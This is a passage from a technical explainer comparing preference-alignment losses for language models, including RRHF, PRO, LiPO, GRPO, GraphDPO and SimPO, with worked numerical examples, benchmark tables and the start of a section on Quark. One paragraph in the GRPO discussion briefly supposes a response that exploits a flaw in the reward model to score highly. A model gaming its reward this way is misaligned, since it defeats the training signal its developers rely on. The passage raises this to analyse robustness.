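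Treating the six pairs as separate Bradley–Terry comparisons gives a probability of only 0.014 that all six come out right. That calculation assumes six independent judgements, which could contradict one another, whereas a single ranking is always consistent, so if A beats B and B beats C, then A beats C. Haldar, Xing and Song (2026) argue in *Divergence based Ranked Preference Alignment for LLMs* that splitting a ranking into pairs is statistically inefficient for this reason.

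This argument applies less clearly to RRHF. Its loss has no probabilities in it, and its pairs together still contain the whole ranking. What changes between losses is how hard each one pushes on each response. The table shows the initial pushes in the example, where a positive number raises a response's score:

| Loss | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RRHF's ranking loss | +2 | −1 | +1 | −2 |
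| Bradley–Terry loss on all six pairs | +1.55 | +0.25 | −0.16 | −1.65 |
| Plackett–Luce loss | +0.77 | +0.28 | +0.23 | −1.27 |

RRHF lowers B, the second-best response, because it counts only pairs that the model ranks in the wrong order. The other two losses also count pairs already in the right order, so B gains from its comparisons with C and D.

RRHF's ranking loss reached zero when the scores were −1.00, −1.05, −1.25 and −1.30. With those scores, the Plackett–Luce probability of the correct order is still only 0.057, so the Plackett–Luce loss is 2.87 and training with it would keep spreading the scores apart. This gives the policy a clearer preference, but training has no natural stopping point, and something else has to keep the policy's writing fluent.

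### How PRO and LiPO use the ranking

*Preference Ranking Optimization for Human Alignment* (Song, Yu and colleagues, 2024) introduces PRO, a method built on the Plackett–Luce loss. Like RRHF, PRO scores responses by their length-normalised log-probability and adds an SFT loss on the best response, so the two methods differ mainly in their ranking term.

PRO can also use the sizes of the rewards. At each stage, it multiplies the score of every other remaining response by the gap between that response's reward and the winner's, and multiplies the winner's score by the largest of these gaps. Song and colleagues wanted to penalise clearly bad responses more than those nearly as good as the winner.

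As written, the formula doesn't always do this. Log-probabilities are negative, so multiplying one by a large gap makes that response count for less in the sum. In the first stage of the example, the downward push on D falls from 0.28 to 0.25, while the downward push on B, the near miss, rises from 0.31 to 0.69. The upward push on A changes most, growing from 0.77 to 2.86, which is more than twice the combined downward push on the other three.

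That may explain an odd result in PRO's ablations. With three candidates per prompt, one of them from Alpaca, the trained model scored 58.72 out of 100 on a reward model not used in training. It scored 58.40 without the reward gaps and 59.71 without the SFT loss. Without either, the score fell to 32.33 and the text degraded badly. Either component directly raises the probability of the best response, which seems to be enough to keep all the probabilities from falling together.

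Liu, Qin and colleagues (2024), in *LiPO*, approach the problem through learning-to-rank, the field that studies how to order search results. They show that DPO and PRO correspond to losses already known there, and class RRHF with the pairwise ones. Their own preferred loss, LiPO-λ, takes the Bradley–Terry loss on all pairs and gives each pair a weight:

$$\Delta_{ij} = \left|2^{\psi_i} - 2^{\psi_j}\right| \cdot \left|\frac{1}{\log(1+\tau_i)} - \frac{1}{\log(1+\tau_j)}\right|$$

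Here $\psi$ is a quality label between 0 and 1, and $\tau$ is the response's position in the policy's current ranking. The first factor is large when two responses differ a lot in quality. The second is large when swapping them would change the top of the list.

Suppose the policy currently ranks the four responses in the order B, D, A, C, and each label is the response's average chance of beating a member of the list. A's label is 0.75, B's is 0.57 and C's is 0.47. LiPO-λ gives the pair A and B a weight of 0.14, but A and C only 0.03. A and C differ more in quality than A and B, but they hold the last two places, where a swap matters little. LiPO-λ is still a sum over pairs, but Liu, Qin and colleagues call it listwise because each weight also depends on the other candidates.

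They tested these losses on a small policy, a T5 model with 770 million parameters. It sampled eight responses to each prompt, and a much larger model compared them. DPO on all pairs, the Plackett–Luce version of DPO and LiPO-λ all improved when the lists grew beyond two responses. LiPO-λ improved the most and was the only one to keep improving with every increase in list length.

### Order and magnitude

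RRHF and the plain Plackett–Luce loss use only the order of the rewards. Liu, Qin and colleagues object that such losses treat labels of 0.99, 0.50 and 0.01 the same as labels of 0.51, 0.50 and 0.49, although the second list is nearly a three-way tie.

GRPO, the relative of PPO that drops the value model, uses the distances. It gives each response in a group an advantage:

$$a_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_k)}{\text{std}(r_1,\dots,r_k)}$$

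The four rewards in the example have a mean of 0.625 and a standard deviation of 1.08, so the advantages are 1.27, 0.35, −0.12 and −1.50. If the rewards were instead 2.0, 1.9, 1.8 and −1.0, the order would be the same, so nothing would change for RRHF. But C would be nearly as good as A, and its advantage would rise from −0.12 to +0.50, so GRPO would make C more likely instead of less.

GRPO is closely related to P3O. Averaging the differences between A's reward and each of the four rewards in its group, including its own, gives 2.0 − 0.625 = 1.375, which is GRPO's advantage before it divides by the standard deviation. For methods that use reward differences, such as P3O, averaging over all pairs in a group is therefore equivalent to subtracting the group's mean.

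The distances help when they are accurate, but they also bring errors in the rewards into training. Suppose D exploits a flaw in the reward model and scores 10. The group's mean jumps to 3.4 and A's advantage drops to −0.36, so GRPO would make A less likely, even though it is the best answer that doesn't exploit the flaw. RRHF's ranking loss would wrongly put D on top, but would still rank A above B and C. However, RRHF's cross-entropy term would also train the model to imitate D.

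Dividing by the standard deviation creates another problem. If the rewards in the example were a hundred times smaller, from 0.02 down to −0.01, the advantages would be practically the same. Differences that small may be pure noise in the reward model, but GRPO would give them about as much weight as the original differences.

Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Reward-aware Preference Optimization*, compared training on only the order of two responses with training on the size of the gap between their scores. The test was unusually clean because the same large reward model, Nemotron-4-340B-RM, labeled the training responses and judged the trained models, so its labels were correct by definition. DPO used only the order of each pair and in effect has an infinite target gap, so it always pushes the policy's implied rewards for the two responses further apart. The paper's own method, RPO,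 trained the policy until the gap between those implied rewards matched the gap in the judge's scores.

Even with perfect rewards, the magnitudes didn't help. Starting from an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model, DPO's responses beat the SFT model's on 70.5% of test prompts, compared with 69.1% for the best offline version of RPO trained on pairs. That difference is within the margin of error. With 70 billion parameters, DPO's rate was 81.7% and RPO's was 78.7%.

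That seems to conflict with Wang and colleagues' finding that weighting RRHF's pairs by their reward difference improved it considerably. One explanation is that the size of the difference mostly indicates how reliable the order is. Wang and colleagues used learned reward models, which often order close pairs wrongly, so giving those pairs less weight helped. When the judge is right by definition, there are no wrong labels that need less weight.

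Magnitudes can also come from people's ratings. Sun, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Listwise Direct Preference Optimization with Multi-Dimensional Preference Mixing*, replace the fixed order with a target share for each candidate, and mix the targets for criteria such as helpfulness and honesty. On six standard benchmarks, Llama 3 8B averaged 63.26% accuracy with this method and 58.44% with DPO, while Qwen2 7B averaged 61.49% and 60.52%. The method changes both the loss and the information in the labels, so it is hard to tell which change helped.

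### Do more candidates help?

Adding a candidate to the list may improve the best response, gives the model more text to train on, and makes the ranking more detailed. Only the more detailed ranking is a benefit of ranking itself.

PRO's experiments mix the effect of ranking more responses with the effect of training on better ones. Song and colleagues trained LLaMA 7B on pairs of responses from Anthropic's Helpful and Harmless dataset, then added a third response from ChatGPT. PRO's score rose from 55.35 to 67.97. But the score for plain SFT on the best response rose more, from 48.83 to 63.83, and SFT uses the ranking only to pick that response. Most of PRO's improvement probably came from having better text to imitate.

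In an ablation of PRO, ranking the two losing responses against each other added less than a point. Keeping only the first stage of the loss, in which the best response is compared with all the others, lowered the score from 67.97 to 67.75. With a third response from Alpaca, the score fell from 58.72 to 58.11.

Variety among the responses may matter more than detail. When Song and colleagues extended the lists to four responses, adding one from Alpaca and one from Curie, a weaker OpenAI model, worked better than adding two from Alpaca. They suggest that diverse bad examples teach the model more about what to avoid.

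Sun, Zhang and colleagues compared two and four responses per prompt with the same prompts and starting models, and found no significant gain:

| Version of RPO | Starting model | Two responses | Four responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| KL-based | 8B | 69.1% | 70.2% |
| KL-based | 70B | 78.7% | 77.1% |
| Squared distance | 8B | 63.3% | 60.1% |
| Squared distance | 70B | 72.1% | 76.1% |

Each pair in the data combined the highest-scoring of several samples with a random one, so the pairs already contained the best text available. Drawing new samples during training made a much bigger difference. With four responses, it raised the 8-billion-parameter model's win rate against the SFT model from 70.2% to 78.6%.

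*Beyond Pairwise* (Tang and Feng, 2025) reports larger gains from rankings, but much of the improvement comes from the shape of its loss. Its framework, RCPO, can use any statistical model of how people choose from a set. One option is the Plackett–Luce formula, cut off after the first one or two choices. Another is a Mallows model, in which the better of two responses is preferred with a fixed probability, however large the gap between them.

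They generated responses to a standard set of prompts, ranked them with a reward model, and trained Llama 3 8B Instruct on the ranked responses. GPT-4.1-mini compared the trained model's answers with those of older GPT-4 models on the AlpacaEval 2 and Arena-Hard benchmarks. The length-controlled win rate corrects for judges' preference for long answers.

| Loss | Feedback | AlpacaEval win rate | Length-controlled | Arena-Hard |
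|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | One pair | 40.2% | 41.2% | 32.6% |
| DPO | All pairs implied by the top two | 38.5% | 33.0% | 29.6% |
| Plackett–Luce | Best of five | 48.1% | 41.3% | 35.6% |
| Plackett–Luce | Top two of five | 47.7% | 40.1% | 35.8% |
| Mallows | One pair | 48.7% | 39.3% | 36.5% |
| Mallows | Best of five | 51.2% | 39.2% | 36.3% |
| Mallows | Top two of five | 53.0% | 42.0% | 37.2% |

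Switching from DPO to the Mallows loss on single pairs raised the AlpacaEval win rate by 8.5 points. Ranking the top two of five answers instead of using pairs added another 4.3 points. On the length-controlled measure, the total change from DPO to the best Mallows version was only 0.7 points, so longer answers may explain much of the raw gain. Ranking the top three or four of the five instead didn't help, with AlpacaEval win rates of 52.6% and 51.1%.

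Summing over pairs, as RRHF does, is evidently not a handicap in itself. DPO got worse when Tang and Feng trained it on all the pairs, but the Mallows loss is also a sum over pairs. It originally counts the comparisons that the policy gets wrong, and Tang and Feng replace that count with a smooth curve so that they can train on it. RRHF instead adds up the sizes of the errors.

The losses differ most on pairs that the policy gets badly wrong. If the policy scores the worse response 4 points higher on DPO's scale, DPO pushes at 98% of its maximum strength. The Mallows push is close to zero, because it is strongest when the two scores are equal and fades as they separate in either direction. This makes the Mallows loss less sensitive to wrong labels, since a pair whose scores strongly contradict its label may well be mislabelled. RRHF lies between the two, pushing equally hard on every misordered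 pair, however large the error.

Haldar and colleagues compared DPO with its Plackett–Luce version for the same number of training steps. They measured the rank correlation between the model's length-normalised log-probabilities for five responses and the correct order of those responses, where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is no relation. On Qwen2.5 0.5B, the correlation was 0.031 before training, 0.100 after training on pairs and 0.113 after training on rankings. On two other models, the ranked version was ahead by only about 0.005. It also used more computation per step, since a list of five responses contains more text than a pair.

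Haldar and colleagues' own loss, f-RPO, made a bigger difference. It treats high-ranked and low-ranked responses as samples from two distributions and trains the policy to tell them apart, which raised the correlation on the same small model to 0.165. Their rankings were also cleaner than most, because they kept only lists in which the reward model's scores were well separated.

Training also takes longer with more candidates. Tang and Feng measured 2.3 hours of training with pairs under the Mallows loss and 3.5 hours with five candidates. The depth of the ranking barely affected the training time.

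### Ties

A total order can include distinctions that the scores don't support. If a scorer only checks whether an answer to a maths problem is correct, eight samples form two groups, correct and incorrect, and any ranking within a group is arbitrary. The Plackett–Luce loss still pushes one correct answer above another.

Liu, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Pairs*, avoid this with GraphDPO, which compares each response with all the responses in strictly worse groups and doesn't compare tied responses with each other. If A and B are correct and C and D are wrong, one term of the loss compares A with C and D, and another compares B with C and D, but no term compares A with B.

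They trained small Qwen3 models on maths and programming problems, with eight samples per prompt for every method. DPO used only the best and the worst of the eight. The figures are percentages of problems solved:

| Method | GSM8K (school maths) | MATH-500 (competition maths) | APPS (programming) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 85.59 | 84.00 | 68.67 |
| DPO | 87.05 | 82.70 | 68.35 |
| PRO | 88.82 | 82.30 | 68.84 |
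| LiPO | 89.65 | 85.40 | 68.96 |
| GraphDPO | 92.42 | 87.40 | 72.93 |

PRO used all eight samples but did little better than DPO, and slightly worse on MATH-500. GraphDPO was clearly ahead on all three tests. On GSM8K its graph has only two levels, correct and incorrect, so its advantage there can't come from a more detailed ranking. Liu, Sun and colleagues attribute that advantage to GraphDPO's treatment of ties and its comparison of each good response with all the bad ones.

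RRHF leaves out exact ties because its ranking loss sums only over pairs in which one reward is strictly lower. This helps when the rewards come from a correctness check, but much less when they come from a learned reward model, which almost never gives two responses the same score.

GraphDPO also improved with more samples. Its accuracy on GSM8K was 88.78% with two samples per prompt, 92.04% with four and 92.42% with eight. Some of this gain comes from having more usable data, because a prompt gives nothing to compare if its samples are all correct or all wrong. The model solved about 81% of the problems before training. If every problem had an 80% chance of success, two samples would include both a right and a wrong answer 32% of the time, four samples 59% of the time and eight samples 83% of the time.

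Adding a single good example can help nearly as much as sampling more answers. When Liu, Sun and colleagues added a verified solution to each prompt, accuracy with two samples rose from 88.78% to 91.81%. With eight samples, it rose by only 0.33 points.

### Unreliable rankings

Long rankings also require harder judgements. The best of five responses may be obvious, but the order of the third and fourth often isn't. In *Distributionally Robust Listwise Preference Optimization*, Wu, Qian and colleagues (2026) tested the effect of wrong judgements. They trained Qwen3 models on ranked lists of four responses, with some of the rankings deliberately corrupted, and measured how well the models' scores matched uncorrupted rankings. They used Kendall's τ, which is 1 for a perfect match and 0 for no relation.

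Their remedy is a robust loss that mixes the ordinary Plackett–Luce loss with the loss for the worst possible ranking:

$$L_{\text{robust}} = (1-\rho)\,L_{\text{PL}}(\text{observed order}) + \rho\,L_{\text{PL}}(\text{worst order})$$

The worst order lists the responses from the lowest current score to the highest, so it is easy to find. In the running example it is C, A, D, B, with a loss of 3.78. With $\rho = 0.05$ the combined loss is 3.36, barely above the original 3.33. Once the policy's scores are far apart, though, the worst order becomes very improbable and its loss grows, so the extra term discourages extreme confidence in any ranking.

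| Training rankings | Model | DPO on pairs | Plackett–Luce | Robust, $\rho = 0.05$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 0.6B | 0.298 | 0.288 | 0.276 |
| Clean | 8B | 0.316 | 0.362 | 0.347 |
| Closest neighbours swapped in every list | 0.6B | 0.261 | 0.244 | 0.262 |
| Closest neighbours swapped in every list | 8B | 0.281 | 0.322 | 0.327 |
| Worse response moved to the top of every list | 0.6B | 0.036 | 0.119 | 0.154 |
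| Worse response moved to the top of every list | 8B | 0.039 | 0.103 | 0.146 |

Swapping responses that were close together in the ranking did limited harm, even when every training list had such a swap. Moving a worse response to the top prevented the models from learning most of what they otherwise could. DPO was affected most, presumably because a pair gives little information beyond which response is better, while a longer list still has the remaining responses in the correct order. With uncorrupted rankings, training on the full list helped the larger model but not the smaller one.

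Wu, Qian and colleagues also trained the models online, with a reward model ranking each new set of samples. They then measured the share of prompts on which the reward model preferred the trained model's answer to the SFT model's. For the 8-billion-parameter model without the robust term, this share fell from 67.2% with two samples to 65.6% with four. With the robust term ($\rho = 0.05$), it rose from 69.5% to 71.9%. The robust term helped at both list lengths, but the extra samples helped only when the term was used.

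## Does RRHF perform as well as PPO and DPO?

Yuan and colleagues concluded in 2023 that RRHF performs about as well as PPO. In later tests by other groups, it did worse than PPO and DPO, and in one of them it did no better than SFT. Those tests agree fairly well, but they may not have been fair to RRHF because, as far as the papers show, none of them used it with a ranked list of several candidates, which it was designed for.

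### The 2023 comparison with PPO

Yuan and colleagues applied RRHF and PPO to LLaMA, Alpaca and a fine-tuned version of Alpaca, all with 7 billion parameters. RRHF trained on six candidate responses per prompt, four from the model and two from the dataset. The same reward model ranked RRHF's candidates, supplied PPO's rewards and scored the final responses.

| Starting model | Before training | After PPO | After RRHF |
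|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA | −1.89 | −1.62 | −1.34 |
| Alpaca | −1.18 | −1.03 | −1.03 |
| Alpaca, fine-tuned on the dataset | −1.46 | −1.25 | −1.19 |

These RRHF runs drew their samples with diverse beam search, a form of beam search that makes the samples more varied. RRHF's best single-round result on Alpaca, −0.96, came from top-p sampling, the random sampling that PPO also used. That beats PPO by only 0.07, which under the Bradley–Terry formula means a person would prefer RRHF's response about 52% of the time.

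RRHF had its biggest lead on LLaMA, but it also raised the perplexity of the model's responses from 20.8 to 67.1, while PPO raised it to 42.5. Perplexity measures how poorly another language model predicts a text. Ordinary beam search avoided the increase, with a perplexity of 17.0 and a reward of −1.27.

RRHF also learned from the dataset's two responses, which PPO did not use. Without them it scored −1.08 on Alpaca, slightly behind PPO.

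Crowd workers then compared 100 pairs of responses from the two Alpaca models. They preferred RRHF in 27 pairs and PPO in 25, and called the other 48 ties. If a tie counts as half a win, RRHF scored 51%, with a margin of error of about 7 points, so the test could easily have missed a moderate advantage for either method. The workers also often disagreed. On 30 pairs that they all judged, two workers agreed 57.7% of the time on average, although they gave opposite verdicts on only about 16% of pairs.

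The workers also preferred RRHF's responses to the dataset's preferred responses, by 59 to 11 with 30 ties. It's hard to tell how much of this is due to RRHF, because Alpaca's responses before RRHF training already scored higher on the reward model than the dataset's preferred responses (−1.18 versus −1.24). Yuan and colleagues did not ask people to compare RRHF with Alpaca before this training, which would have been a more useful test.

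The PPO baseline has a weakness too, because its settings came from trlX, an open-source reinforcement learning library, and were chosen for a different model with 6 billion parameters. PPO is sensitive to its settings, so it would probably perform better with ones tuned for this model. The results may still be close to what a small team would get from PPO without much tuning.

RRHF took four to six hours to train on eight A100 GPUs. Yuan and colleagues give no training time for PPO, but a version of RRHF that drew new samples during training, as PPO does, took about 30 hours.

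Wombat, a chatbot trained with RRHF, took four hours to train on the same hardware and outscored the original Alpaca by 616 points to 567. It lost to ChatGPT by 548 to 669, mainly because of weaker logical reasoning. There was no PPO version of Wombat to compare it with. The 2023 experiments also don't include DPO, which appeared a month after RRHF.

### RRHF against a stronger PPO

Xu and colleagues wanted to know why PPO did poorly in academic comparisons when products such as ChatGPT relied on it. They trained Llama 2 7B on Anthropic's dataset with several methods and graded the responses with an OpenAssistant reward model that they had not used in training. They also had GPT-4 compare each method's responses with the SFT model's on 100 prompts. They gave it each pair in both orders and counted contradictory verdicts as ties.

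| Method | Reward | Wins against SFT | Ties | Losses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | 0.532 | – | – | – |
| RRHF | 0.523 | 29 | 37 | 34 |
| PRO | 0.529 | 34 | 33 | 33 |
| DPO | 0.611 | 53 | 31 | 16 |
| Iterative DPO | 0.678 | 54 | 33 | 13 |
| PPO | 0.718 | 58 | 29 | 13 |

RRHF's small deficit against SFT could be due to chance, but its deficits against DPO and PPO are too large for that. In a direct comparison, GPT-4 preferred PPO to DPO by 42 to 30 with 28 ties, as did human judges, by 45 to 29 with 26 ties. *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback* (2026) still cites the GPT-4 result as evidence that DPO can fall short of PPO.

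The refinements to PPO that Xu and colleagues recommend explain little of why RRHF kept up with PPO in 2023 but fell so far behind in 2024. They normalised the advantages, used much larger batches and slowly updated the reference model towards the policy. Together, these changes raised PPO's reward on this dataset only from 0.706 to 0.718. They mattered far more on programming problems, where PPO without them did worse than SFT on one of the two benchmarks.

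Basic settings had a larger effect. Raising the weight of the KL penalty from 0.1 to 0.2 cut PPO's reward from 0.718 to 0.629, not far above DPO's. Settings borrowed from another model could easily have lowered PPO's reward by that much in 2023. A weak PPO baseline could explain why RRHF once looked as good as PPO, but not why RRHF failed to beat SFT.

The choice of candidates might explain RRHF's poor result. Xu and colleagues do not say which candidates they gave RRHF, and their appendix gives training details only for DPO and PPO. If RRHF had only the dataset's two responses, a poor result would be unsurprising, since training on those two alone had already made Alpaca worse in 2023. In that case, RRHF's cross-entropy term would mostly have trained the model to imitate the dataset's preferred responses. PRO, which includes a similar term, also performed about as well as SFT.

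DPO's result complicates this explanation. DPO trained on the dataset's pairs and still scored 0.611, so the pairs contained useful information that RRHF, if it trained on the same data, did not learn. Better candidates would probably still have helped RRHF, since iterative DPO, which trains on the model's own new samples, labelled by a reward model, scored 0.678.

The judges also differed. In 2023 the reward model that graded RRHF had also ranked its training candidates, which favours any method that learns that model's quirks. The OpenAssistant result fits Wang and colleagues' finding that a second reward model scored RRHF below the original Alpaca. But PPO was also trained against one reward model and graded by another, and it still improved a lot. A real gain can therefore still show under an independent judge.

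PPO's borrowed settings probably explain much of its apparent parity with RRHF in 2023. The choice of candidate responses and judge probably explains at least part of RRHF's failure to beat SFT, but we can't tell how much of that failure is due to RRHF's loss without knowing what the candidates were.

In one respect, RRHF's loss is safer than DPO's. Xu and colleagues illustrate a flaw in DPO with three possible responses. The reference model gives the first two a probability of 0.5 each and never produces the third, and the data contain a single comparison, in which the first response beats the second. DPO's loss depends only on the ratio between those two, so it reaches its minimum as soon as the second has zero probability. A policy that gives the first response a probability of 0.1 and the third 0.9 therefore minimizes the loss, even though the third response may be terrible. PPO can't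 arrive at this policy, because the KL penalty for producing something the reference model never produces is infinite.

RRHF can't end up with that policy either, although it has no KL penalty. The ranking loss would be zero, but the cross-entropy term would be −log 0.1, or 2.3, and would fall to zero only when the first response had all the probability. But this term protects the policy by making it imitate the best candidate, which also ties the policy to that candidate's quality.

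DPO's flaw matters in practice when the data cover too few kinds of response. When Xu and colleagues trained on only one part of the dataset, DPO's reward dropped to 0.544, barely above SFT, while PPO's was 0.602. They did not test RRHF in that experiment or on programming, where PPO's advantage was largest. On a set of competition problems, the PPO-trained model solved 22.4%, the SFT model 15.2% and the iterative DPO model 3.2%.

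### SimPO keeps the score and changes the loss

SimPO comes closest to being a repaired RRHF. Meng and colleagues kept RRHF's score but replaced its loss. With $p_w$ and $p_l$ as the scores of the better and the worse response, SimPO's loss for one pair is

$$L_{\text{SimPO}} = -\log \sigma\big(\beta(p_w - p_l) - \gamma\big)$$

Here $\beta$ sets the scale of the score difference and $\gamma$ is a target margin. SimPO has no cross-entropy term.

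In the running example, the best response, A, starts with a score of −1.2 and the worst, D, with −1.0. SimPO's loss on this pair starts at 2.13 with $\beta = 2$ and $\gamma = 1.6$, the values Meng and colleagues used for one of their models. RRHF's five training steps moved A to −1.0 and D to −1.3, at which point RRHF's ranking loss was zero. At those scores, SimPO's loss would still be 1.31, and its gradient would push the scores apart with 83% of its initial strength. The push would continue, though more weakly, even after A reached the target margin, a lead of 0.8 per token.

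Meng and colleagues compared the two methods with DPO and six others on four starting models. The "Base" models were pretrained models that they had fine-tuned on chat data themselves, and the "Instruct" models were finished chatbots from Mistral and Meta. GPT-4 Turbo judged the responses. The figures are length-controlled win rates on AlpacaEval 2:

| Method | Mistral-Base | Mistral-Instruct | Llama-3-Base | Llama-3-Instruct |
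|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | 8.4% | 17.1% | 6.2% | 26.0% |
| RRHF | 11.6% | 25.3% | 12.1% | 31.3% |
| DPO | 15.1% | 26.8% | 18.2% | 40.3% |
| SimPO | 21.5% | 32.1% | 22.0% | 44.7% |

RRHF beat the starting model every time, a better result than in the test by Xu and colleagues. It trailed DPO by between 1.5 and 9 points, and SimPO by more. It ranked between fourth and eighth among the nine methods. On Arena-Hard, a benchmark of difficult technical questions, it beat DPO once, on Mistral-Instruct, by 18.1% to 16.3%.

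The score that RRHF and SimPO share evidently doesn't explain RRHF's weaker results. When Meng and colleagues set SimPO's margin to zero, its win rate on Mistral-Base was still 16.8%, ahead of both DPO and RRHF. The margin therefore accounts for 4.7 of the 9.9 points between RRHF and SimPO on that model, and for only 1.2 of 6.8 points on Mistral-Instruct. The rest must come from other differences, such as SimPO's smooth loss, which keeps widening the score gap in pairs that are already in the right order, and its lack of a cross-entropy term. The experiment didn't separate the effects of these two differences.

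SimPO also improved results outside automatic benchmarks. Training Google's Gemma 2 9B with SimPO raised the model from 36th to 25th place on Chatbot Arena, a leaderboard based on user votes.

This comparison doesn't test RRHF's ability to rank many candidates. For the Instruct models, Meng and colleagues sampled five responses to each prompt but kept only the best and the worst, so RRHF learned from one pair per prompt instead of ten. The effect of this is unclear, because RRHF seems to learn mostly from the best candidate, which it still had, and the evidence that longer rankings help is mixed.

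Meng and colleagues tuned the methods more carefully than is usual in such comparisons. They tried four weights for RRHF's cross-entropy term and searched for the best learning rate for every method. But the highest rate they tried was a twentieth of the one Yuan and colleagues used, and they trained for one pass over the data instead of three. RRHF may have needed larger updates, although its math results suggest that the updates were already large enough to harm the model. Mistral-Base solved 28.1% of GSM8K problems before this training and only 4.8% after RRHF, compared with 21.8% after DPO and 22.2% after SimPO.

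That collapse may be specific to one run. On Mistral-Instruct, RRHF lowered the score only from 40.5% to 37.8%, while SimPO lowered it to 35.3%. Meng and colleagues suspect that drops in maths may come partly from the training data, the settings or a mismatch in prompt format.

### RRHF in recent research and practice

By 2025, RRHF had become a baseline that newer methods beat. Tang and Feng included it in their comparison of losses on Llama 3 8B Instruct. In the table, UltraFeedback is a public collection of prompts. The judge compared each model's answers to the UltraFeedback test prompts with the dataset's preferred responses.

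| Method | AlpacaEval, length-controlled | Arena-Hard, GPT-4.1-mini as judge | Arena-Hard, GPT-5-mini as judge | UltraFeedback |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 24.8% | 23.6% | 20.9% | 42.5% |
| RRHF | 31.0% | 27.1% | 22.3% | 44.3% |
| DPO | 41.2% | 32.6% | 25.9% | 62.4% |
| SimPO | 44.2% | 33.5% | 27.2% | 50.2% |

The order is the same as in the SimPO paper, except that DPO beats SimPO on UltraFeedback. RRHF's gains over the untrained model are small on the last two measures and could be noise. Tang and Feng report exactly the same AlpacaEval win rates and standard errors for RRHF and SLiC-HF, a related ranking method. This looks like a copying error, so RRHF's AlpacaEval figure needs some caution. The two methods' Arena-Hard and UltraFeedback results differ slightly and support the same conclusion about RRHF.

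More recent work on rankings tends to leave RRHF out of its experiments. Haldar and colleagues cite it as a method for learning from ranked feedback, but chose the Plackett–Luce version of DPO and the Mallows method as the strong baselines for their own loss. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) guides practitioners in choosing among PPO, DPO, SimPO and two other methods, but not RRHF. It recommends SimPO for most people with moderate computing power and reasonable data, and PPO when the preference data are too narrow and the budget allows four to eight times the training cost.

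The guide also cites a finding that better preference data improved results by 8%, while switching from DPO to PPO improved them by 2.5%. If that holds generally, a team using RRHF would gain more from improving its candidate responses than from switching to a better loss.

Tang and Feng mention that Meta used DPO for Llama 3, and DeepSeek uses GRPO. RRHF's remaining practical attraction is its simplicity, but that is a much smaller advantage over DPO than it was over PPO. Meng and colleagues found that SimPO, by not needing a reference model, cut training time by about 20% and peak memory by about 10% compared with a standard version of DPO. RRHF shares this saving because it doesn't need a reference model either.

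## How does Quark use reward tokens, and how much unwanted text did it remove?

Quark, short for Quantized Reward Konditioning, trains a model on scored samples, as RRHF does. It uses reward tokens, which mark how well each text scored and later let a developer ask for the best kind. Unlike RRHF's loss, Quark's never compares one text with another. In 2022, Lu and colleagues tried Quark on GPT-2, a language model that OpenAI released in 2019, to reduce toxic text, unwanted sentiment and repetition.

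### The training loop

Quark starts with a pretrained model, a set of prompts and a scorer, and repeats three steps:

1. Sampling: the policy writes a continuation of each prompt and the scorer grades it. The result goes into a pool that also holds the texts from all earlier rounds.
2. Sorting: Quark orders the whole pool by reward and cuts it into $K$ equally large groups, the quantiles. Each quantile has its own reward token.
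3. Learning: the policy trains on texts from every quantile, with the quantile's token in front of the prompt.

The first samples come from the original model, because it hasn't yet learned what the reward tokens mean. Developers can also fill the pool with an existing dataset. In later rounds, the policy generates samples with the highest-reward token in front of every prompt, so sampling concentrates on the kind of text that has scored well so far.

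Suppose the pool holds only the four responses from the running example, with rewards of 2.0 for A, 1.0 for B, 0.5 for C and −1.0 for D. If $K$ is 2, the policy trains on A and B with the upper token, and on C and D with the lower one. The policy then uses the upper token to sample two new responses, which score 2.5 and 1.5. The sorted pool is now 2.5, 2.0, 1.5, 1.0, 0.5, −1.0, so B drops into the lower half and gets the lower token. The lowest reward paired with the upper token has risen from 1.0 to 1.5.

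Like RRHF's ranking loss, Quark uses only the order of the rewards, so it doesn't need the value model that PPO uses to adjust for the general level of reward. Quark also ignores differences within a quantile, so A and B would share a token even if A's reward were 100.

The toxicity experiment used 85,000 training prompts, and the policy generated new samples 16 times over 8,000 updates. If each round covered every prompt, as the algorithm prescribes, the automatic classifier scored about 1.4 million texts, more than people could realistically have rated. Training took about 100 GPU hours.

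Each update is supervised learning, but Lu and colleagues call the whole loop online, off-policy reinforcement learning. It is off-policy because much of the pool comes from earlier versions of the model.

### The objective

Write $c_k$ for the reward token of quantile $k$, and $\mathcal{D}^k$ for the texts in that quantile. Quark maximises

$$\mathbb{E}_{k}\;\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim\mathcal{D}^k}\Big[\log \pi(y \mid x, c_k) \;-\; \beta \sum_t \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi_{\text{ref}}(\cdot \mid x, y_{<t})\,\big\|\,\pi(\cdot \mid x, y_{<t}, c_k)\big)\Big]$$

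Quark samples $k$ uniformly from the quantiles during training. The log-probability term is the ordinary SFT objective with one more token in the input. The sum is the KL penalty, for which the original model receives the prompt without a reward token. Quark therefore needs the policy, a frozen reference model and a scorer.

PPO usually estimates the KL divergence from the one token that the policy happened to produce at each position. Quark computes it exactly, by summing over every token in the vocabulary:

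$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi_{\text{ref}} \,\|\, \pi) = \sum_v \pi_{\text{ref}}(v)\,\log\frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(v)}{\pi(v)}$$

Suppose the vocabulary has only three tokens. The reference model gives them probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and the policy gives them 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1. The exact divergence is 0.09. An estimate from a single token would be −0.34, 0.41 or 0.69, depending on which token appeared in the text. Lu and colleagues suggest that using the exact divergence may make the objective easier to optimise.

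The penalty has a simple effect. At a given position, let $q(v)$ be the share of the quantile's texts that continue with token $v$. Apart from a constant, the objective there is

$$\sum_v \big[q(v) + \beta\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(v)\big]\log \pi(v)$$

and its maximum is at

$$\pi(v) = \frac{q(v) + \beta\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(v)}{1+\beta}$$

The ideal policy is thus a mixture of the quantile's texts and the original model. In the toxicity experiment, $\beta$ was 0.05, so the original model's share was about 5%. If the original model gives a word a probability of 10% and the word never appears at that point in the best quantile, the ideal policy still gives it about 0.5%. The penalty preserves the variety of the original model's language, but it also leaves a small chance of unwanted text.

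### Control codes and the Decision Transformer

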